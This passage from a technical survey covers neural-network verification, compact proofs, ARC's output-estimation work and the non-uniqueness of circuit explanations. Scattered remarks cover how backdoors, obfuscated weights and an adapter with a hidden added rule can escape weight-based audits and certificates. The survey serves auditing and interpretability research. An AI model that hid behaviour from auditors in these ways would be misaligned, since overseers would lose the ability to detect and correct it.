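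Updates for different skills are also very similar, with an average cosine of 0.88. Subtracting the average update left only 11.6% of the total squared size. The remainder contains good clues to the subject. Of the 40 words it pointed to most strongly, 73% occurred in the adapter's own document and 11% in the other test documents. But a list of words doesn't show what to do with them. Similarly, the LoRAcle usually gets the subject of a fine-tune right but may attach a fact to the wrong name.

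A simple test based on the keywords distinguished an adapter's own document from the most similar other document with an AUC of 0.905, so someone checking a downloaded adapter could often use it to detect a false description. The test would probably miss an adapter that matched its description except for a single added rule.

The game adapters with a pointless extra step are a small example of this. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues translated the strongest directions of the weight updates into words. "Inventory" came first for the adapter with the extra-step rule, but it also came first for the ordinary game adapter, as did most other commands. The word did stand out when they ran the models and compared activations. In one layer, which they chose after seeing the results, it ranked first for the adapter with the rule and 447th and 5,113th for the other two.

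## Calculating a network's outputs from its weights without running it

Running the game-playing adapter revealed an extra step that the strongest directions in its weights had not. But each run covers only one input. For some questions, a calculation from the weights can instead cover a whole region of inputs. The strictest methods give guaranteed bounds, and the loosest give estimates that are usually close.

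### Interval bounds

Suppose someone wants to know what the XOR network can output when each input lies anywhere between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation works out a range for each neuron from the ranges of the values that feed into it:

1. The total x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the sum neuron.
2. The overlap neuron receives the total minus 1, which lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, its range is [0, 1].
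3. The output is the sum neuron minus twice the overlap neuron, so it lies between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2.

The true range is [0, 1]. The calculated range, [−2, 2], contains it but is four times as wide. To output 2, the network would need a total of 2 at the sum neuron and at most 1 at the overlap neuron. This is impossible because both neurons depend on the same total, but step 3 includes it because the calculation uses only the two neurons' ranges. In a deep network this can happen at every layer, and the final range may be too wide to be useful.

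Verifiers, which are programs that try to prove such facts automatically, get tighter bounds by keeping formulas instead of ranges. Write s for the total. The sum neuron never switches off in this region, so it equals s. The overlap neuron, ReLU(s − 1), has a bend at s = 1, but it lies between two straight lines. It is never above s/2, the line that joins its values at s = 0 and s = 2. It is never below α(s − 1), for any slope α from 0 to 1. Putting these lines into the formula for the output gives

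f ≥ s − 2·(s/2) = 0

f ≤ s − 2α(s − 1)

With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper bound can still reach 2. With α = ½, s cancels and the bound is exactly 1, so the two lines recover the true range. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises bounds of this kind by gradient ascent. It won the field's 2026 competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

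In larger networks, straight lines are often not enough, and the verifier then splits the problem into cases. If the overlap neuron is off, the total is at most 1 and the output is s. If it is on, the total is at least 1 and the output is 2 − s. In both cases, the output's range is exactly [0, 1]. But n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

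### Why exact verification is hard

Good verifiers avoid most of these cases, but probably no method can avoid them for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every case could therefore be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies them all. One ReLU neuron can evaluate this clause:

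1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. If there are 50 clauses, the network can output 50 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

The inputs must also be exactly or nearly 0 or 1, since otherwise setting every variable to ½ would satisfy every clause. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such values, but their formula also accepts ½. One easy fix is to feed each input x to both inputs of the XOR network and require the output to be zero, which on [0, 1] happens only when x is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different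 values.

These results concern the worst case. They don't imply that any particular trained classifier is hard to verify.

### What size of classifier can be verified

Before 2017, specialised tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 ReLU neurons, which were prototypes for a system that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Some of the original checks took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs completed all 186 standard checks on these networks, each within a 116-second limit.

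Checks on image classifiers usually test whether any small change to the pixels of a given photograph can change the predicted class. The table shows the largest share of these checks that any one program settled, either by proving that no such change exists or by finding one.

| Classifier | Parameters | Checks | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
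| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of its 18 checks allow changes to only one pixel. The ResNet checks are harder than average because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, removed photographs that a basic method could verify. Vibecheck, which did best on TinyImageNet, came second overall. Its developers wrote the program in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

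Certified accuracy is a more useful measure for someone choosing a classifier. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose classification a verifier has proved no permitted change can alter. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the competition was 83.5% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These networks were specially trained to be robust and easier to verify, so an ordinary classifier would probably do worse.

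Larger networks are still harder to verify. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, about twice as many as before, even though it had 1,000 seconds for each.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on which weights it uses to compute its function. A program called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by increasing the number of neurons whose on-off state is uncertain. The two leading verifiers solved all 120 checks in a benchmark built with Relusplitter, but the third-placed verifier solved 78%.

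Verifiers have bugs too. On two tiny vision transformers, a program called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of them. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so the benchmark would hardly penalise a program that wrongly called everything safe. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

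Even a correct proof covers only the inputs it was stated for. A certificate for faint changes to one photograph doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger changes a few pixels a lot. Verifying a property over nearly the whole input space is practical mainly for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input collision-avoidance networks.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

Knowing what algorithm a network uses can make a proof much shorter, though a verifier doesn't need to know it. For example, on the square, the XOR network's output depends only on the sum of its inputs and bends only where that sum is 1. Evaluating the network at sums of 0, 1 and 2 is therefore enough to prove that its output stays between 0 and 1.

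In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no separate layers of neurons. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starts, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy across the 16.8 million possible inputs.

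The networks all use roughly the same mechanism. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the weights, this appears as one dominant component in the SVD of the product of the matrices that determine attention. That component has a singular value of about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next largest, and depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention.

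A proof in this framework has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights always gives a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The other is that calculation, carried out on one network's weights. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
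|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. To cover the sequence 7, 3, 50, 12, the proof uses simpler sequences that also end in 12 and have 50 as their largest number, but contain at most one other number, either 7 or 3. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

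The next shortcut uses more of the mechanism. Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the proof treats them as a group and assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them. The proof also bounds several parts of the network separately. This loosens the result in the same way as the intervals in the XOR example, because two parts that depend on the last number in the sequence may have their worst cases at different last numbers.

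Gross and colleagues reduce this slack by splitting one part into an average and a small remainder, then combining the average with the other part before looking for the worst case. Without this split, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. The networks are just as accurate in either case, and the guarantee is lower only because the argument loses more information.

The guarantee can therefore serve as a test of an explanation. A mistaken explanation can make the guarantee weaker, but not false. For example, some of the proofs assume that a single SVD piece describes the attention matrix. Among proofs of the same length, these gave better guarantees for networks where the assumption was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to measure the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

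The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and replacing the whole product with one SVD component causes little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately would take less computation, but a proof would then have to allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. For example, a thousand errors of size 1 add up to 1,000 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 32 if their signs are random. Using the smaller total in a proof requires a reason why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists.

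Later work has extended the approach, but not yet to large networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses how ReLU neurons combine waves, a step that Nanda and colleagues had to study by running their network. It interprets the neurons as rectangles that approximate the area under a curve, with widths and heights given by the weights. The aim is to bound the layer's behaviour without evaluating it on every input, so that the computation grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs instead of their product.

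*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could derive a proof from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but finds features across several layers at once. According to the paper, the proof is unlikely to give a meaningful guarantee, because a list of features leaves out most of how the features interact. The paper instead uses the proof to derive a measure of those interactions, and applies that measure to find groups of related features and to train crosscoders whose features interact less.

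### Estimating the average output

Gross and colleagues suggest avoiding the accumulating errors by settling for an argument that is right in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, now works mainly on estimates based on such arguments.

We can calculate the XOR network's average output exactly if both inputs are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. Their total, s, averages 1, and so does the sum neuron. The total has a triangular distribution, with density 2 − s between 1 and 2, so the overlap neuron's average is the integral of (s − 1)(2 − s) from 1 to 2, which is 1/6. The average output is therefore 1 − 2·(1/6) = 2/3.

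Exact integrals like this quickly become impractical as networks grow. A common approximation is to treat the values inside the network as Gaussian (following a bell curve), so that only their mean and variance are needed. The total in the XOR network has mean 1 and variance 1/6. For a Gaussian with that mean and variance, the averages after the ReLUs are about 1.001 for the sum neuron and 0.163 for the overlap neuron. The estimated output is therefore 0.675, with an error of about 0.009. Averaging the network's outputs on random inputs would take about 760 inputs to be as accurate.

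The Gaussian approximation tends to be better in wide networks, because each neuron adds up hundreds of values, and such sums are usually close to Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) builds on this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks. Its method, cumulant propagation, also tracks how the values depart from a Gaussian.

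Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants of a layer are its neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure the departure from one. The method chooses a highest order K and proceeds through the network:

1. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs. In the experiments, each input is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so all the other cumulants are zero.
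2. At each weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants with an exact formula. For example, the new means are the matrix times the old means.
3. At each activation function, it approximates the function with polynomials and uses them to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs, dropping terms that should be small.
4. At the end, it returns the estimated means of the outputs.

In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is usually only about 1/√n, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When deciding which terms are small, Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat those that involve the same neuron more than once. With this and one other correction, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Without the corrections, it doesn't fall as the width increases.

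### How it compares with sampling

For a network of width n, sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to get an error of about ε, and each input takes about n² operations per layer, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor proportional to n. The theorem applies to random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. It leaves out constant factors, which get worse with depth.

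The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth as many operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because its code isn't optimised.

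The advantage is especially useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a step that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Their method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. A random sample of that size would have about a 1% chance of containing the event at all, and if it did, the resulting estimate would be about 100 times too high.

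ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an idealised example of how much it could help to know a network's structure. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million probability. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total. Estimating them separately works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, an alarm would be a trillion times more likely than the estimate.

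### Why trained networks are harder

Training can create this kind of hidden dependence. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important. The method tracks only the lowest orders, so it may miss them.

Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 equally often, and the product of their outputs is always +1. Any two of them are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three independent neurons. But all three are +1 on a quarter of inputs instead of an eighth. The third-order cumulant captures this difference. If ten neurons were related in the same way, only a tenth-order cumulant would capture it, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ different groups of ten. The method can't check them all, so it needs some way to identify the group that matters.

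ARC calls this extra information "advice" and hopes to build it up during training. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. The starting case is a random network, since every network begins with random weights, and each training step would then update the advice slightly. The advice could be as long as the list of weights and needn't make sense to a person, unlike a compact proof, which people shorten by understanding the mechanism.

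There is also reason to think the final weights may not be enough. One ARC researcher, writing for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible. It would rewrite any program, including a neural network, so that nobody could efficiently learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. Analysing weights obfuscated this way would be hopeless, but an observer who had watched the network develop could have recorded its structure before it was hidden.

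This argument shows that final weights can be insufficient, as do Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors. It doesn't show that ordinary training hides structure in the same way. If ARC is right that analyzing ordinary networks also requires the training record, this is a problem for anyone who downloads a classifier, because published models usually don't include that record.

Some results cover partly or fully trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees no longer hold once the weights start to change. An earlier project, which Jacob Hilton of ARC describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*, studied rare outputs of trained transformers with one to four layers. Methods with access to the networks' internals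 did better than plain sampling.

Photographs pose a further problem because nobody has a formula for their distribution. The researcher proposes learning the distribution from samples but still analysing the network through its weights. He reasons that training may have shaped a network to look good to its developers, but that nothing has made the data misleading in this way.

### What would test the idea

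ARC conjectures that for any training method there is a second procedure, requiring about as much computation, that monitors the training and produces advice for an estimator. With this advice, the estimator should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. A fair test has to use questions chosen at random after the advice is produced, because otherwise the advice could contain the answers.

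A first test of ARC's view could use small trained networks. It would give the same estimator the final weights, with and without advice from the training record, and compare both versions with sampling. If only the version with the record did as well as sampling, that would support ARC's view. If the final weights were enough, the record would be unnecessary at least for networks like those, though not for deliberately obfuscated ones.

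Nobody has yet done this convincingly. The ARC researcher says the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice. He thinks good toy examples would be a major success and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's public contest to improve its estimators won't settle the matter, because it uses random networks.

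## Whether the weights determine a single explanation

Two correct explanations of how a network produces its outputs may differ, even though the weights fix those outputs and so any two correct calculations of their average must agree. Researchers who work out a circuit usually present it as the mechanism, which assumes that the weights allow only one correct explanation.

Networks with different weights can compute the same function in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza networks do for modular addition. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence about mechanism, but someone with the weights could in principle still see which algorithm each network uses. It is easy to confuse this with a second claim, that several explanations can fit a single network equally well even when every weight is known. That would be a problem for reading the weights themselves.

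### Different weights, same behaviour

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track parity. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in its hidden units. After each binary digit, the network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

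To find out which units carry the parity, the researchers ran each network on three digits (the base) and on three others (the donor). They replaced the activations of some units in the base run with those from the donor run, then ran the network on three more digits (the continuation). If the replaced units carry the parity, the final answer should be the parity of the donor digits followed by the continuation. For example, with base 101, donor 100 and continuation 010, the unmodified network answers "odd", and a successful replacement changes the answer to "even".

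Six units form only 63 possible sets, and there are 512 combinations of digits, so He and colleagues could calculate every success rate exactly. They called a set sufficient if it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in 1 network.

This doesn't prove that the networks use different algorithms, since a network could store the same parity in more units. The 90% cutoff also explains some of the variation. In one network, the best set of three units crossed the cutoff during training, so the circuit size fell from four to three, although accuracy was 100% before and after.

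Language models also differed in this way. On sentences that name two people, repeat one name and should end with the other, GPT-2 Small needed three attention heads to produce the answer. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. In each of those five, only one pair of the 144 heads was sufficient, so the weights determined a single smallest set at that cutoff for sufficiency.

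### How many experiments a claim needs

Nobody can run a language model on every input, so claims about its circuits usually rest on samples. He and colleagues calculated how large a sample has to be. They consider the mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the real one among all those that would make the claim false. D* is the average amount of evidence that each experiment provides against this rival when one chooses the experiments as well as possible. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below α, one needs on average at least

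log(1/α) / D*

experiments. Suppose the claim is that a certain set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the set in fact always succeeds, the rival is a set that succeeds 90% of the time, and each success provides log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, of evidence against it. The minimum is then 29 experiments, which makes sense because a 90% success rate has less than a 5% chance of producing 29 successes in a row. If the true rate is 95%, the minimum is about 180, and if it is 91%, about 5,200. A claim can therefore be true but very expensive to establish.

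If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. He et al. constructed a recurrent network and a feedforward chain whose outputs are identical when they are read. Input-output tests at that moment can never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The bound applies to people who learn about a mechanism only by experiment. It doesn't limit proofs from the weights, like those of Gross and colleagues, and the parity networks were small enough to need no sampling. But He and colleagues point out that open weights don't remove the need to sample, because there are too many possible prompts to test them all.

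They tested their method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of heads, no larger than a given size, is sufficient, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each claim. Showing that no pair of heads is sufficient took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, because they had to rule out every pair. The usual practice of measuring success on a batch of prompts is much less reliable. With 100 prompts, it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

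### One set of weights, several explanations

Certifying that a circuit is sufficient doesn't show that it is the only sufficient one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues trained fully connected networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for them to check every possibility and list every valid explanation. They searched both by finding circuits and then interpreting them, and by proposing algorithms and then looking for them in the network. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

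The XOR network shows that one circuit can have several interpretations. Its sum neuron is on when at least one input is on (OR), and its overlap neuron is on when both are (AND). The output can be read as "OR but not AND", but "exactly one of OR and AND" also fits all four inputs, because the two rules differ only when AND is true and OR is false, which no input produces. Each combination that never occurs doubles the number of rules that fit, so larger networks can have far more interpretations.

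An intervention can decide between these two rules. Setting the sum neuron to 0 and the overlap neuron to 1 gives an output of −2, which means class 0, so "OR but not AND" is right. The earlier description, that the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two, also passes this test. The two remaining explanations are compatible here because "at least one" is a less detailed version of the count.

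Rival circuits can arise when parts of a network cancel. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six parts, whose outputs the network combines by XOR (written ⊕). The parts output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. Everything except x₂ cancels, so the network outputs x₂. There are 64 possible circuits, counting every subset of the parts, and stricter requirements leave fewer of them:

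| Requirement | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|
| Correct on every input | 16 |
| Correct, and removing any single part breaks it | 8 |
| Correct, and removing any group of parts breaks it | 5 |
| Correct, with the fewest parts | 1 |

The five circuits in the third row are the part that outputs x₂ directly and four pairs of parts that compute it as x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂). Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts selects the direct one. But removing any one of the first five parts from the full network changes the output, so there is no reason to single out the direct circuit as the mechanism.

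It isn't clear how much this matters in large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and varied the input statistics, using Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices an analyst could reasonably make either way, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both results could be right, since the studies varied different things. The second is more worrying for audits, because two honest auditors could submit conflicting accounts of the same model.

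### Finding the smallest explanation

Even if everyone agreed to prefer the smallest explanation, they would still need a way to find it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied this problem for explanations in terms of input features. A "sufficient reason" for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a linear classifier outputs yes when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3, and the input is (1, 1, 0). Then x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself.

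For linear classifiers, one can find the smallest sufficient reason quickly by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the decision. For ReLU networks, the problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones such as exact verification. The extra difficulty comes from having to search many candidate sets of inputs and, for each one, rule out a counterexample among all possible values of the other inputs. The problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

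Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for circuits. Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's answer on one input is NP-complete, and finding one that works on all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

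An easier goal is a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which only has to contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one for a single input, we can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The whole network gives the right answer and an empty one usually doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron changes the answer from right to wrong. Binary search finds that neuron in about ten tests for a network of 1,000 neurons. The guarantee is weak, however, since all 16 correct circuits in the six-part example are quasi-minimal.

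Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which deletes components one at a time if the behaviour barely changes, is suited to this easier problem. This would explain why such methods often produce circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail outside the data used to find them.

As with verification, a particular trained network may still be easy to explain despite these worst-case results. For the parity networks, one can try all 63 sets. In the language model audits, there were up to 10²⁶ sets of the permitted size, but a search that proposed promising heads usually found a sufficient set. One such set is enough to prove that a small circuit exists, and the theorems don't rule out finding it by guessing.

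Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits in small image classifiers and prove that each circuit's output stays close to the full network's for all small changes to the chosen images. These circuits were on average only about one to three neurons or filters larger than those found by sampling. But finding one took about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second by sampling.

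Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely that existing methods give poor or inconsistent results, which could also happen if the problem were easy but the methods were bad.

### What the weights leave out

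Some explanations are right only for certain inputs. Suppose someone uses the XOR network on data where the two inputs are never on together. The overlap neuron then never switches on, the sum neuron alone determines every output, and "it checks whether either input is on" is a complete explanation. If both inputs can be on, this explanation is wrong. The weights are the same in both cases. They determine the network's output for any input, but not which inputs it will receive.

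A circuit can therefore look correct because researchers tested it on too few inputs. When Hadad and colleagues found circuits by sampling, between 9.5% and 46.5% of them, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful to the full network under every small change to the inputs. All the circuits found with proofs stayed faithful, because the method guarantees it.

The weights also don't specify what anything inside the network refers to. A network that adds modulo 12 could have the same weights whether its numbers stand for hours on a clock or notes in a musical scale. An image classifier's weights determine which patterns of pixels activate a neuron, but to call that neuron a finger detector, one also has to know that fingers produce those patterns in the photographs the network receives. In images from another source, something else might produce the same patterns, and the label would be wrong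 even though no weight had changed.

### Choosing between explanations

One response is to demand more of an explanation. Parameter decomposition requires that everything an explanation leaves out can be removed, in any combination, without changing the network's answer. In the six-part example, this rules out the one-part circuit, because removing just one of the parts that output x₁ changes the answer. The only minimal circuit left contains all five parts that aren't always 0. This circuit seems to describe the network more fairly because it includes the parts that cancel, but it is also the longest of the eight circuits in the table's second row.

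More than one circuit can meet the requirement. Take the network that computes XOR as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and add an exact copy of each neuron. The output doubles, but the class stays the same. Any circuit with one copy of each neuron gives the right class, whichever of the other neurons one removes. There are four such circuits, and they differ only in which of the identical neurons they include, so a preference for small or simple circuits doesn't favor any of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same argument with a different example. All four circuits compute the absolute difference of the inputs, so an explanation that doesn't specify which copies the circuit includes covers all of them.

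One can also define the explanation so that it has to be unique. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a definition from the 1980s that keeps only the information about a system's past that helps predict its future. Applied to the outputs of a parity network, it gives two states, odd and even. These states are the same for all 30 of He and colleagues' networks, whether they store the parity in two units or four, so the definition avoids the ambiguity only by leaving out the mechanism.

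Other papers, including *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), recommend combining several criteria. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits for how well they preserve the model's behaviour, how localised that behaviour is, and whether the circuits are minimal. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

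Such tests can expose a bad explanation, but several explanations may pass them. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can count as faithful, complete and minimal by the standard formulas and yet contain a smaller circuit that does too. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and minimal.

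*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that researchers at least state their assumptions when they present a circuit as the cause of a behaviour. They might assume, for example, that the circuit includes every causal pathway, or that the intervention doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask whether two models share an interpretation, because there is no precise definition of a valid interpretation.

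By Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard, an explanation can be useful without being unique. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit they found to predict that long lists would fool the model. This prediction would be just as useful if another circuit also explained the model's ordinary answers.

Successful edits are weaker evidence about how a network normally works. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many different changes to a model's activations lead to indistinguishable behaviour. For example, if the XOR network has a spare neuron with an outgoing weight of 0, a vector that changes the answer when added to the activations has the same effect whatever amount it adds to the spare neuron. Extra assumptions can make the direction unique, for example that it is sparse or that it has to work in several settings.

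One explanation that works may be enough to predict or correct a particular behaviour, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour needs more, because a circuit can fully explain a classifier's answers on ordinary images while a backdoor elsewhere in the weights stays inactive. A skilled attacker can make such a backdoor infeasible to find.
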